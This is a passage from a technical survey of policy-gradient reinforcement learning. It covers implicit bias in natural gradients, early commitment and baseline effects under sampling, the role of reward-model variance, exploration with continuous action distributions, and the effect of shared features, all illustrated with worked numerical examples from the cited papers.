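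When transitions are deterministic, episodes have a fixed end and γ approaches 1, the limit given by the rule is the starting policy conditioned on making no mistake. In the two-step example, the uniform policy produces four equally likely sequences, and three succeed. Two of those three begin with A, so A gets a probability of 2/3. Treating each whole sequence as one action in a single decision gives the same result, because the natural gradient then preserves the ratios between successful sequences. Discounting shrinks the later penalty for B, so γ = 0.9 gives A a probability of 0.651.

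### What "maximum entropy" refers to

Müller and Cayci call their limit the generalised maximum-entropy optimal policy. If the starting policy is uniform, the Kakade divergence equals a constant minus the average entropy of the policy over the states it visits, so the closest optimal policy is the one with the highest average entropy. Choosing A more often raises this average because the agent can still act randomly after A but not after B.

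The same phrase often refers to a different policy, which divides probability equally among the optimal actions in each state. This policy maximises entropy in each state separately, regardless of where the actions lead. In the example, it takes A with probability 0.5. Müller and Cayci write the maximum-entropy optimal policy in this form in a later theorem about regularised training, but the example shows that this policy does not always minimise their divergence. The two policies are the same when all the tied actions in a state lead to the same later cost.

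### A natural gradient on states and actions

The natural gradient depends on which probabilities are used to measure distance. Müller and colleagues study a version that measures change in the whole state-action distribution. Their result for linear programs applies to this version, so it converges to the optimal state-action distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting one.

This KL divergence equals the Kakade divergence plus a second term, the KL divergence between the two distributions over states. In the two-branch example, choosing A more often also changes how often the agent visits the two later states, and the second term penalises that change. The final odds in favour of A fall to 2^(0.9/1.9), a probability of 0.581. The reward, the starting policy and the softmax parameterisation are unchanged, so the difference from 0.651 comes entirely from the choice of distance.

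The results of Müller and colleagues cover tabular softmax, escort and log-linear policies. Under the escort parameterisation, the policy that plain gradient ascent selects depends on the power p. The natural gradient removes this dependence when the parameterisation can express every policy and every small change to it. The distance built into the method then determines which policy is selected.

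Practitioners have also used the state-action distance. *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (2010) limits how far the state-action distribution moves in each update. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) explains that, apart from a change in the learning rate, this amounts to mirror descent with relative entropy (KL divergence).

### A bound on the path when values are estimated

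All of these calculations use exact values. In *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, Hu, Ji and Telgarsky use estimates instead. In an actor-critic method, a critic estimates Q from experience and an actor uses the estimates to update the policy. Their agent learns from a single trajectory with no resets. It has no entropy bonus, no forced random actions and no limit on the size of its weights.

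The policy is a softmax over linear scores, and its weights start at zero, so it begins uniform. Rewards and transitions are also linear in the features, which allows the critic to represent Q correctly. In the tabular case the actor's update is the natural policy gradient. With high probability, every policy along the way satisfies

KL(π̄, πᵢ) ≤ ln k + 1/(1 − γ)²

Here k is the number of actions and π̄ is the policy that chooses uniformly among the optimal actions in each state. The KL divergence is an average over the states that π̄ visits. Müller and Cayci restate this result with k as the number of iterations, which would let the bound grow during training, whereas the original bound stays fixed.

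The proof relies on the fact that while the policy stays within this distance of π̄, it keeps moving through the environment well enough for the critic to learn accurate values, and accurate values keep the next policy within the distance. To ensure this, the critic collects on the order of t² ln t samples before each of t policy updates. The trajectory length needed to come within ε of the best return grows like 1/ε¹⁶, so the theorem is better evidence about the mechanism than about how efficient real training is. Natural gradients based on a few sampled actions can behave much worse, as the proofs of early commitment show.

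The bound allows nearly any observable split between two tied actions, including an even one. With two actions and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 100.7. Even in a state where the agent spends all its time, a policy could satisfy it while giving one of the tied actions a probability of around 10⁻⁸⁸.

The theorem also sets the step size according to a total number of updates fixed in advance. A larger number of updates means a different run with smaller steps, so the result does not describe the limit of a single infinite run. It does establish that an optimal action's probability stays bounded away from zero in the states that π̄ visits. This is enough to keep the agent exploring, which was the purpose of the proof.

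### Convergence with finite steps

Rewards can converge while the policy keeps moving among optimal policies. *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods* (Li and Wei, 2026) proves that the policy also converges for a broad family of mirror descent methods with exact values and any constant step size. The distance measure must come from a convex function that sums the same one-variable function over the actions and meets standard technical conditions. KL divergence and squared distance both qualify.

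Li and Wei's main lemma is that the policy converges if the shortfalls in value, summed over all steps, have a finite total. In the two-branch example, the log-odds of A move at each step by an amount proportional to the remaining shortfall after B, so a finite total shortfall means a finite total movement. Earlier theorems bounded the shortfall after k steps only by a constant times 1/k. The sum of 1/k grows without limit, so Li and Wei had to prove sharper bounds for the late stages of training.

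Whether training actually stops depends on the distance:

- With squared distance, the policy reaches an optimal policy in finitely many steps and then stays there.
- With KL divergence, every action keeps some probability at every finite step. The policy approaches its limit exponentially fast.
- With the Hellinger mapping, based on the function −√(1 − x²), training stops in finitely many steps if every state has tied optimal actions. If any state has a single best action, convergence takes forever.

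Li and Wei's theorems guarantee that the limit exists and is optimal, but they give no formula for which optimal policy it is. They do show that the natural gradient keeps the probability of every tied optimal action positive in the limit, unlike plain softmax, which can eliminate such an action.

A formula that depended only on the starting policy and the distance could not be right for finite steps, because the step size also affects the result. In the two-branch example, the natural gradient gives the following limits:

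| Step size | Final probability of A |
|---|---|
| Infinitely small | 0.651 |
| 0.1 | 0.656 |
| 1 | 0.704 |
| 5 | 0.907 |

With larger steps, the agent makes a bigger adjustment towards A before it has corrected its behaviour after B. All four final policies earn the maximum return. For a single decision, the natural gradient reached the same end point with any step size, so the dependence on step size appears only with sequential decisions. Müller and Cayci's formula is accurate here for steps of 0.1 or less but becomes inaccurate for very large ones.

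The final policy also depends on the step size η when squared distance is used. The corresponding method, projected Q-ascent, adds ηQ to the probabilities in each state and then moves to the nearest valid distribution. With η = 0.1, it stops after ten updates with a probability of 0.624 on A. With η = 1, it stops after one update with a probability of 0.725 on A. As η shrinks, this final probability approaches 0.6125.

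Müller and Cayci extend their formula to other distances by replacing the KL divergence in each state. With squared distance, the formula also gives 0.6125. Their theorem about the limit does not strictly apply here, because it assumes that the flow can run forever without any probability reaching zero. The agreement in this example suggests that the formula may hold somewhat beyond the cases covered by the proof, though one example cannot establish that.

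### Letting a fading penalty choose

An explicit penalty can instead determine which optimal policy training reaches. Li and Wei describe an earlier method, homotopic policy mirror descent, that adds a regularisation penalty and gradually weakens it during training. With suitable schedules for the penalty and the step size, its policies converge to the maximum-entropy optimal policy. If this means an equal split among the optimal actions in each state, the agent in the two-branch example ends with a probability of 0.5 on A, and the lead from early training disappears.

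A penalty that fades to nothing does not always produce an equal split, so its precise form matters. In Müller and Cayci's penalised solutions, the probability of A tends to 0.651 as the strength τ goes to zero. At small τ, the future penalty makes B worth less than A by about 0.9 τ ln 2. The best policy's log-odds of A over B equal this difference divided by τ, so they stay near 0.9 ln 2 however small τ becomes. Dividing instead by a second temperature that shrinks more slowly than τ would make the log-odds tend to zero.

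In *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) combine vanishing entropy regularisation with a technique they call temperature decoupling. They prove convergence to a particular optimal policy, which in one version of the method samples all optimal actions uniformly. Their work is motivated by a problem close to the one here. Reinforcement learning methods generally ignore every property of a policy except its expected return, which makes it hard to say what a successful agent will do.

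Sethi, Šiška and Zhang (2024), in *Entropy annealing for policy mirror descent in continuous time and space*, prove that mirror descent with a suitably fading entropy penalty approaches the solution of the unpenalised problem. When the actions are discrete, the error is of order 1/S after running time S. This is a weaker result than identifying which optimal policy the method reaches, because where several exist, a rate of this kind describes only how fast the reward improves.

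Explicit and implicit selection differ most visibly after the reward has reached its maximum. Li and Wei note that, for some distances, homotopic mirror descent reaches the set of optimal policies in finitely many steps and then generally keeps moving within it towards the policy with maximum entropy. Without the penalty, mirror descent stops at the first optimal policy it reaches.

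## Proofs of slow learning and early commitment

The results for exact natural gradients describe which optimal policy training eventually reaches. Real runs stop earlier and estimate the gradient from sampled actions, so they can end at a suboptimal policy. Plain softmax updates shrink when the policy rarely takes the best action, so a run that starts out strongly favouring a poor action can keep favouring it for a very long time. Sampled updates can also make a poor action so likely that the agent never tries the alternatives again.

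### Small updates for rare actions

A plain softmax policy gradient step changes an action's logit by η · π(a) · A(a), so a rare action gets a small update however good it is.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example with three actions, exact gradients and a step size of 0.4. The starting policy earns 0.149 on average, and its first step looks like this:

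| | Best action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Starting probability | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Advantage | 0.851 | 0.751 | −0.049 |
| Change in logit | 0.0034 | 0.0150 | −0.0184 |

The second action's logit rises more than four times as fast as the best action's, only because the policy takes the second action more often. The policy therefore moves towards always taking the second action, and needs more than 7,000 steps to move away from it. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy is close to optimal after 100 steps.

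In the solution to the small-step equations for this example, the best action's probability rises to about 3% in the first 40 steps, while the third action's probability drops quickly. The best action's probability then falls to about 0.38% near step 2,000, when the second action has more than 99%. At that point the best action's advantage is 0.1, so each step adds about 0.4 × 0.0038 × 0.1 = 0.00015 to its logit. It becomes as likely as the second action near step 7,600. The exact natural gradient leaves out the probability factor and adds 0.04 to the log-odds of the best action over the second at every step, so the two become equally likely after about 40 steps.

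Mei and colleagues prove that plain softmax always recovers eventually. For a single decision with exact gradients, rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.4, the shortfall in reward after t steps is at most 5/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability of the best action during training. In the example, c is about 0.0038, so the bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.01 only after about 35 million steps, whereas the calculation above reaches that level after about 7,800. The theorem therefore establishes convergence, but its bound can greatly overestimate the time needed. From a uniform start with K actions, c is at least 1/K, and the bound becomes 5K²/t.

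For sequential decisions, the proof also requires that episodes can start in every state and that the step size is at most (1 − γ)³/8. The constant c is then the lowest probability of an optimal action in any state at any time during training.

Mei and colleagues also prove that the shortfall is eventually at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards, so no better analysis could improve on the 1/t rate. The gradient can be small even when the policy is far from optimal. With rewards (5, 4, 4) and probabilities of 0.002, 0.498 and 0.5, the policy falls short by 0.998, but the gradient has a length of less than 0.003.

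An entropy bonus makes convergence exponentially fast because it keeps every probability away from zero, but the policy converges to the optimum of a different objective. With a bonus of strength 0.1, the optimal policy for that objective takes the second action in the example 27% of the time. Mei and colleagues suggest training with the bonus first and then turning it off. They regard the bonus as an aid to optimisation, whereas the usual explanation is that it encourages exploration. Their gradients are exact, so exploration cannot explain the speed-up in their setting.

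### Other ways out of a corner

In a second paper, *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove that gradient ascent on softmax scores must be sensitive to its starting point. A corner is a policy that always takes the same action, and they call the region around a poor corner a "gravity well". They propose the escort parameterisation, introduced earlier, as a way to escape it.

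The escort gradient shows why this helps. With power p, the unnormalised weight of an action grows at a percentage rate proportional to π^(1 − 2/p) times its advantage. For an action with a probability of 0.0038, π^(1 − 2/p) is 1 when p = 2, about 0.06 when p = 4 and about 0.01 when p = 10. The corresponding factor under softmax is 0.0038. As *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) notes, an escort policy with a large power behaves much like softmax, so the benefit shrinks as p grows.

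Even a policy with a well-chosen starting point can end up in a corner if the environment changes after training has converged, as Garg (2021) points out in *Analysis of an Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*. The old best action then has nearly all the probability, and the new one has almost none. Garg proposes a different gradient estimate that uses noise in the rewards and errors in the critic to move the policy away from the corner, deliberately giving up an unbiased gradient for faster recovery.

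*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) instead changes how much each action contributes to the update. Near a corner, lowering the logits of bad actions returns most of their probability to the dominant action and can initially reduce the best action's probability. The method scales each action's term according to its advantage multiplied by its surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability), which suppresses the contribution of rare harmful actions. In a limiting version for single decisions, the time to leave the region near a poor corner grows only logarithmically with the initial probability ratio. The theory has a known counterexample, but a neural network trained with the method on an image-based task still recovered from bad starts faster than with the standard gradient.

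### Delays that compound over a sequence

In the three-action example, the starting policy was already close to a poor action. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) shows that sequential problems can create the same difficulty even when the starting policy is uniform.

Their theorem assumes exact gradients, a tabular softmax policy, and a uniform distribution over starting states. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount factor γ is above 0.96, and the step size η is below (1 − γ)²/5. For any sufficiently large number of states S, there is a decision process with at most three actions per state in which training needs at least

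(c₁/η) · S^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

steps to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07. Here c₁ and c₂ are fixed positive constants. The exponent itself grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards matter.

The construction is a chain of states. In each main state, one action ends the episode with a reward of about 0.5. The best action gives no immediate reward but leads further along the chain, where an agent that acts well can earn nearly 1. At the start the agent does not act well there, so the best action has a lower expected return than ending the episode, and training lowers its probability. A third action gives about 0.5 and has a small chance of leading two states along. Once the agent has learned to act well in that later state, the third action becomes the most likely one for a while.

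The best action becomes clearly better than both alternatives only later. By then its probability is tiny, and so are its updates. The longer this takes, the lower the probability it starts from. Li and colleagues prove that, up to constants, a state's learning time is at least the 1.5th power of the time needed two places further along the chain. If one state took 1,000 steps, the next states, moving back up the chain two places at a time, would need about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. The chain ends in a large group of identical states, each of which gets only a small share of the gradient, so even the first waiting time is long.

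The exact natural gradient avoids the problem. It brings the shortfall below ε within on the order of 1/((1 − γ)²ε) steps, regardless of the number of states. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes another remedy from earlier work, which adds a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. With this penalty, the bound on the number of steps is polynomial in the size of the problem.

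Li and colleagues chose the rewards so that the delays would compound, and they require S to be at least a constant times (1 − γ)⁻⁶. At γ = 0.97, that is 1.4 billion times a constant whose value they don't give. The theorem therefore does not show that slow learning of this kind is common. But the mechanism does not require such a large S. If an action is useful only once later skills have developed, plain softmax training can push its probability close to zero before then.

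### How a baseline can decide which action wins

Sampling changes which methods look best. Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average update unchanged, and most work on baselines has aimed to reduce the variance of the updates. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that a baseline can also determine which action the policy ends up taking, even when the variance is held fixed.

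Their simplest case has two actions with rewards 1 and 0. Let θ be the log-odds of the better action, p its probability and b the baseline. Each natural gradient update uses one sampled action:

- Drawing the better action adds η(1 − b)/p to θ.
- Drawing the worse action adds ηb/(1 − p) to θ.

The average change is η whatever the value of b. But if b is negative, drawing the worse action lowers θ, which makes that action more likely to be drawn next time. Chung and colleagues call such an update committal.

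With b = −1, a step size of 1 and equal starting probabilities, drawing the worse action first raises its probability from 50% to 88%. A second such draw raises it to 96% and a third to 98.5%. The probability of drawing only the worse action, from the first draw onward, is about 41%. Chung and colleagues prove that this probability is positive for any fixed negative baseline and any positive step size. In their simulations of 100 runs with b = −1, between 5% and 22% settled on the worse action, with more failures at larger step sizes.

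A baseline of 0.5 removes the problem, because then both draws raise θ. To separate this effect from that of variance, Chung and colleagues start from the baseline with the lowest variance, here 1 − p, and add or subtract the same amount ε, which gives equal variance in both cases. If they subtract more than 1, the policy can converge to the worse action. If ε is less than 1, the policy converges to the better action in probability whether they add or subtract it, meaning that the chance of the policy being any given distance from that action shrinks to zero.

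With three actions, training with the lowest-variance baseline can still settle on a suboptimal action. Chung and colleagues used rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and a starting policy that took the best action about 0.6% of the time. They ran 15 simulations with each baseline. Some runs with the lowest-variance baseline, and some with that baseline lowered by 0.5, ended at the action worth 0.7. All the runs with the baseline raised by 0.5 found the best action, though they could take longer. The lowest-variance baseline can fall below 0.7, and drawing the action worth 0.7 then makes that action more likely. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 raises the best action's relative probability on every draw. Chung and colleagues prove that such a baseline leads to the best action with probability one, despite its higher variance.

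A similar pattern appeared in a grid of four rooms with goals giving rewards of 0.3, 0.6 and 1, where the goal with the highest reward was furthest away. Lower baselines made the policy nearly deterministic sooner. With the lowest-variance baseline reduced by 1, the agent settled on behaviour that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines produced better returns but left the policy more random than the optimal policy. The experiment used exact action values, so errors in estimating them cannot explain the difference.

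Committal updates also affect ties. Suppose two actions both earn 1, and training uses the sampled natural gradient with no baseline, a step size of 1 and equal starting probabilities. Exact gradients would leave the even split unchanged, but with sampling, the first draw raises one action's probability to 88%. The same calculation as before then gives an 82% chance that the agent never takes the other action again. The resulting preference comes from a single random draw, though it might look like a property of the reward or the starting policy.

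### The committal rate

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) measures how strongly an algorithm commits to an action a by supposing that it draws a at every step. The committal rate is the largest power α for which 1 − π(a) shrinks at least as fast as t^(−α), where t is the number of steps.

The natural gradient without a baseline raises the logit of a sampled action by ηr/π(a), which is at least ηr. Over t consecutive draws of the same action, the total probability of the other actions therefore falls exponentially, and the committal rate is infinite. The plain softmax gradient raises the logit by only ηr(1 − π(a)), so the updates shrink as the action becomes more likely. The remaining probability then falls like 1/t, and the committal rate is 1.

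This difference determines whether the policy can keep drawing the same worse action forever. The probability that it does is the product of the action's probabilities at each step. If the chance of drawing something else falls exponentially, the sum of those chances is finite and the product is positive. If it falls like 1/t, the sum is infinite and the product is zero. Mei and colleagues prove that an algorithm reaches the optimum with probability less than one if its committal rate is above 1 for any worse action that the starting policy can take.

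| Update | Exact gradients | One sampled action per update |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax gradient | Shortfall shrinks like 1/t | Converges to the best action in probability |
| Natural gradient without a baseline | Shortfall shrinks exponentially | Can lock onto a worse action |
| Gradient rescaled to a fixed length | Shortfall shrinks exponentially | Can lock onto a worse action |

The feature that makes plain softmax slow with exact gradients thus partly protects it when gradients come from samples. Mei and colleagues describe convergence for plain softmax as almost sure (with probability one), but the theorem they state for it is the weaker one in the table. A committal rate of 1 rules out choosing one bad action forever, but they note that a low rate does not by itself guarantee success. For example, an algorithm that never updates has a rate of zero, so it cannot learn despite its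 low rate.

Their analysis assumes positive, noiseless rewards and a unique best action. They prove a trade-off for algorithms that have the same committal rate for the best action and some worse one, and for which drawing the best action every time raises its probability at least as much as any other sequence of draws. Such an algorithm cannot both reach the optimum with probability one and have a chance of converging to a single action faster than 1/t.

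Mei and colleagues use this to explain why popular methods such as PPO and TRPO give different results with different random seeds. If so, it makes sense to run several copies and keep the best one. If each run has an independent 40% chance of failing, six runs all fail only about 0.4% of the time. But unlike the idealised update, PPO and TRPO normally use baselines and limit how far each update can move the policy. The theorem therefore gives a possible cause of seed sensitivity but doesn't show how much of the sensitivity it accounts for.

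### Value baselines and large steps

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that a baseline equal to the policy's current expected reward fixes the sampled natural gradient. In the two-action example, this baseline starts at 0.5, so drawing the worse action raises the better action's probability from 50% to 73%. With the baseline of −1, the same draw lowered it to 12%.

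The value baseline helps by weakening the committal effect, not by reducing variance, which is unbounded with or without it. As the policy concentrates on an action, that action's advantage over the average shrinks. Each action's probability then falls no faster than 1/t, so the agent keeps trying all of them. The paper proves that the policy converges to the optimum with probability one and that the expected shortfall shrinks like 1/t.

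If each action always returns its true average reward, no update lowers expected reward at any constant step size. Noisy rewards are harder because a good action can return a bad sample. The step size in the theorem must then shrink with the sampled action's probability and with the size of its advantage. Computing both this step size and the baseline requires the true average rewards, which a real agent has to estimate. The theorem therefore supports the usual practice of subtracting an estimated value but does not fully cover it.

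*Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2024) proves that the plain softmax gradient converges to the best action with probability one in a single decision with sampled rewards, for any constant step size. Earlier proofs required small steps. But convergence can still take extremely long. Suppose the worse of two actions earns 1, the step size is 10, there is no baseline, and the agent draws the worse action first. Its probability rises from 50% to 99.995%. The chance that the next million draws are all the worse action is about 71%, even though the agent is certain to try the better one eventually.

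In *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*, Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024) tested what large step sizes do in practice. Their agent moves around a square with a nearby goal worth 1 and a goal worth 10 about twice as far away, and it loses 0.01 per time step. They trained policies with 800 randomly chosen step sizes between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁴, using REINFORCE with linear functions and with neural networks.

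Training with step sizes below the best one was slow but usually worked. With larger steps, training took much longer and often failed. The policy's entropy also fell faster with larger steps, and the failed runs stayed on a plateau with low entropy. Jordan and colleagues considered the alternative explanation that large steps overshoot good policies. Performance did drop suddenly in some runs, but this also happened in successful runs, and policies that kept enough entropy could recover. A few runs with low entropy also found the better goal much later.

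The best step size was close to the point where failures began, which makes tuning difficult. PPO showed the same pattern in this environment. Early commitment accounts for most of the failures in Jordan and colleagues' experiments, but not all. Some neural network policies failed even with small steps, particularly with continuous actions, and the paper does not explain why.

### Rewards that barely separate a policy's outputs

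For language models, the reward often comes from a reward model, a network trained to score outputs as people would. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy, which is how often it ranks pairs of outputs correctly. But if it gives nearly the same score to all the outputs that the current policy produces, their advantages are close to zero and the gradient is small, even if the ranking is perfect.

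A small example shows how this can reverse which reward model is better for training. Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, ordered from worst to best. Reward model X scores them 0, 0.01 and 1, which is the right order. Reward model Y scores them 0, 1 and 0.99, which swaps the last two.

| Starting policy | Update to the better output's logit, with X | Update to the better output's logit, with Y |
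|---|---|---|
| Half worst, half middle | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Half middle, half best | 0.2475 | −0.0025 |

The values are for a plain softmax gradient before multiplying by the step size. The first policy improves 100 times faster when trained with Y, the less accurate model. The second improves well with X, while Y very slowly moves it in the wrong direction. Accuracy alone doesn't determine which model is better for training, because that also depends on which outputs the starting policy produces.

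Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, assuming small-step training with exact gradients. The time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount is at least on the order of V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward over the starting policy's outputs. Reducing V by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound holds however accurate the reward model is, so training with a perfect reward model can be slower than training with a less accurate one. They also prove that a reward model that works well for one language model can produce a flat objective for another. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support both conclusions.

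A reward model can have high variance and still be bad, because it may give high scores to bad outputs. A flat objective does not always require a different reward model, since multiplying the scores by a constant, or dividing them by their spread within a group of outputs, makes the updates larger. But this also enlarges any noise in the scores, and it has no effect when every sampled output gets the same score. In that case, a learning signal can come only from a starting policy that sometimes produces better outputs.

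### The width and tails of a continuous action distribution

Robots and other control systems choose actions, such as the force to apply to a joint, from a continuous range. A common policy draws the action from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The policy's expected reward is the reward function averaged over a window of width σ around μ. The gradient therefore follows a smoothed version of the reward function, and wider distributions smooth away small peaks.

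Suppose that the reward has a small Gaussian peak of height 0.5 and width 0.3 at action 0, and a large one of height 1 and width 1 at action 3. If training starts at μ = 0, σ determines which peak the agent reaches. With σ = 0.1, the smoothed reward still has a peak near 0, and the mean stays there. With σ = 1, the small peak disappears from the smoothed reward, which keeps rising from μ = 0 to about 2.98. The mean can follow this slope, and training can then narrow the distribution around the better action.

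Bolland, Louppe and Ernst (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms Implicitly Optimize by Continuation*, connect this to optimisation by continuation, which solves a sequence of smoothed problems to avoid poor local solutions. They show that training Gaussian policies whose mean is a linear function plus a constant, and adding an entropy bonus, can both amount to optimising a deterministic policy by continuation. They argue that the policy's width should be set to avoid local peaks rather than to maximise the current return. A policy on a small peak can increase its return by narrowing immediately, but this removes the smoothing that would have moved it off the peak.

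Exploration depends on the tails of the policy's distribution as well as its width. A Gaussian policy with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3 chooses an action above 3 with a probability of about 10⁻²³. A Cauchy policy centred at 0 with scale 0.3 has much heavier tails and does so about 3% of the time. An agent with the Cauchy policy will therefore find a distant reward that the Gaussian agent would almost never reach.

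The two distributions also respond differently to a distant sample. The factor ∇ ln π for a Gaussian mean is (a − μ)/σ², which grows without limit with the action's distance from the mean. For a Cauchy distribution with scale s, it never exceeds 1/s. In the example, an action at distance 3 gives a factor of 33 for the Gaussian and 0.66 for the Cauchy. Bedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *On the Hidden Biases of Policy Mirror Ascent in Continuous Action Spaces*, note that many convergence proofs assume this factor is bounded, which is false for Gaussian policies. Heavy-tailed policies satisfy the assumption but can make training unstable, so Bedi and colleagues combine these policies with mirror ascent and a running estimate of the gradient.

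In *On the Sample Complexity and Metastability of Heavy-tailed Policy Search in Continuous Control*, Bedi, Parayil and colleagues (2021) analyse how long training stays near one peak before moving to another. In their model, policies with heavier tails tend to settle on wider peaks. A wide peak makes performance less sensitive to small errors in the action, but it need not contain the best single action. For example, suppose one peak has height 1 and width 0.1, and another has height 0.8 and width 1. A Gaussian policy with σ = 0.5 averages a reward of about 0.20 when centred on the first and 0.72 when centred on the second. The wider peak is therefore better for this policy unless training makes the policy much narrower.

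## Proofs and tests of behaviour in unvisited situations

If every action in every state has its own score, an update made in one state leaves all the others unchanged. Real policies share parameters between actions and between states, so each update also affects other actions and states. These effects can prevent the policy from learning the best action, but they can also produce good behaviour in states where the agent has never started.

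### How one update moves other scores

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study linear softmax policies. In these policies, the score of an output y is the inner product φ(y)·θ of its features with the parameters θ. With a single prompt, exact gradients and very small steps, the score of y changes at the rate

Σ π(z) A(z) φ(z)·φ(y)

The sum runs over all outputs z, including y, and A(z) is the advantage of z. If two outputs have features with a positive inner product, an update that raises one output's score also raises the other's. If the inner product is negative, raising one lowers the other.

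The same rule applies between states. In a neural network, the gradient of a score with respect to the weights replaces φ. A small update made for one state changes a score in another state by an amount proportional to the inner product of the two gradients. Unlike the fixed features of a linear policy, these gradients change as the network learns.

### A best output that training never reaches

Shang and colleagues describe a family of examples with three outputs, in which the features of the best output oppose those of a middling one. The numbers below satisfy their conditions. The starting parameters are (−2, 0, 1).

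| | Best | Middling | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Features | (1, 0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.866, 0) | (0, 0, 0.5) |
| Starting probability | 0.030 | 0.604 | 0.366 |
| Probability times advantage | 0.026 | 0.394 | −0.420 |
| Rate of change of score | −0.172 | 0.382 | −0.105 |

Without the influence of the other outputs, the best output's score would rise at a rate of 0.026. But the middling output is also better than average and far more likely, and its gain of 0.394, multiplied by the inner product of −0.5, lowers the best output's score by 0.197. The best output's score therefore falls faster than the bad output's.

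It never recovers. Let V be the expected reward. By the formula above, the logarithm of π(best)/π(bad) changes at the rate

1.5 π(best)(1 − V) − 0.25 π(bad)(1 + V)

The probability of the best output rises relative to that of the bad one only if π(best)(1 − V) exceeds one sixth of π(bad)(1 + V). This condition fails at the start, when the two sides are 0.026 and 0.070. Exact gradients never lower V, so 1 − V can only shrink and 1 + V can only grow. The ratio π(best)/π(bad) also keeps falling, so the condition is never met and the best output remains less likely than the bad one. The policy tends towards always choosing the middling output, and expected reward approaches 0.8 from below.

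Much better parameters exist. For example, θ = (10, 0, 0) gives the best output a probability of 0.99995. Plain policy gradient finds such parameters if it starts from θ = 0, where all three outputs are equally likely. From that start, the best output has a larger advantage than the middling one and is always at least as probable, so its lead grows throughout training. The two runs differ only in their starting policy.

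The outcome also depends on the update rule. These three feature vectors are linearly independent, so the parameters can produce any set of scores. The exact natural gradient therefore behaves as it would with a separate score for each output. From the original start, it raises the log-odds of the best output over the middling one at a constant rate of 0.2, and the policy eventually produces the best output almost every time.

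### When plain policy gradient is sure to succeed

When each action has its own score, plain softmax training always reaches the best action eventually, though sometimes after a very long plateau. The same holds for linear policies with orthonormal features, meaning that each output's feature vector has length one and the inner product of any two is zero.

Other features do not give this guarantee. In the three-output example, the parameters (1, 1.501, −2) make the scores exactly equal to the rewards. So features that can rank the outputs correctly, or even represent their rewards without error, do not guarantee success from every starting policy.

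Shang and colleagues describe the optimisation of linear softmax policies as poorly understood. They cite *Ordering-based conditions for global convergence of policy gradient methods* (2023) and *Rethinking the global convergence of softmax policy gradient with linear function approximation* (2025), among other work, and adapted their three-output result from the 2025 paper. They also note that many existing convergence bounds, including those in the 2025 paper, depend on the best output's lowest probability during training, as does Mei and colleagues' bound for separate scores. Attraction to a middling output can make that probability arbitrarily small.

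### Reward errors that help

Suppose the reward in the three-output example wrongly gives the middling output −1 instead of 0.8. The middling output's advantage becomes negative, so training lowers its score. Because its features oppose those of the best output, this raises the best output's score, at a rate of 0.076 from the start. The policy therefore converges to the true optimum of choosing the best output every time, which it never does when trained on the correct reward.

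Shang and colleagues prove a milder version for orthonormal features. If the best output starts out rare and the middling one common, training with the true reward first concentrates on the middling output and stalls there. Giving the middling output the same reward as the bad ones avoids this. If p is the best output's starting probability, the time to come close to the maximum is at least of order p^(−14/13) with the true reward and at most of order p^(−1) with the altered reward. The difference between the two times can be arbitrarily large, but the ratio of the bounds grows slowly, doubling only when p becomes 8,192 times smaller.

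They also identify errors that do little harm. An output whose reward is below the policy's current average normally loses probability, so exactly how far below average its reward is makes little difference. An error on an output that the starting policy almost never produces also has little effect for a while, but their guarantee for this case weakens quickly with training time. Suppose feature vectors have length at most one and the reward error is 1. To guarantee that the policy's total variation distance from the correctly trained one stays below 0.01, the affected outputs must have a starting probability below about 9 × 10⁻⁷ for one unit of training time, and below 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for two.

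Whether an error helps depends on the features. In one set of simulations, Shang and colleagues kept the rewards at 1, 0.8 and −1 and started the best and middling outputs at probabilities of 0.05 and 0.5. They varied only the inner product between these two outputs' features. The rates in the table follow from the formula for score changes.

| Inner product | Initial rate, best output's score | Initial rate, middling output's score | Result with the true reward |
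|---|---|---|---|
| −1.06 | −0.31 | 0.35 | Longer stall at the middling output |
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.40 | Stall at the middling output |
| 1.06 | 0.54 | 0.45 | High probability on the best output |

When the middling and best outputs have similar enough features, a gain for the middling output also helps the best one, and punishing the middling output can prevent training from reaching the optimum. The theorem's condition for this outcome is demanding, since it can hold only if the wrong reward is lower for the middling output than for the bad ones, rather than equal.

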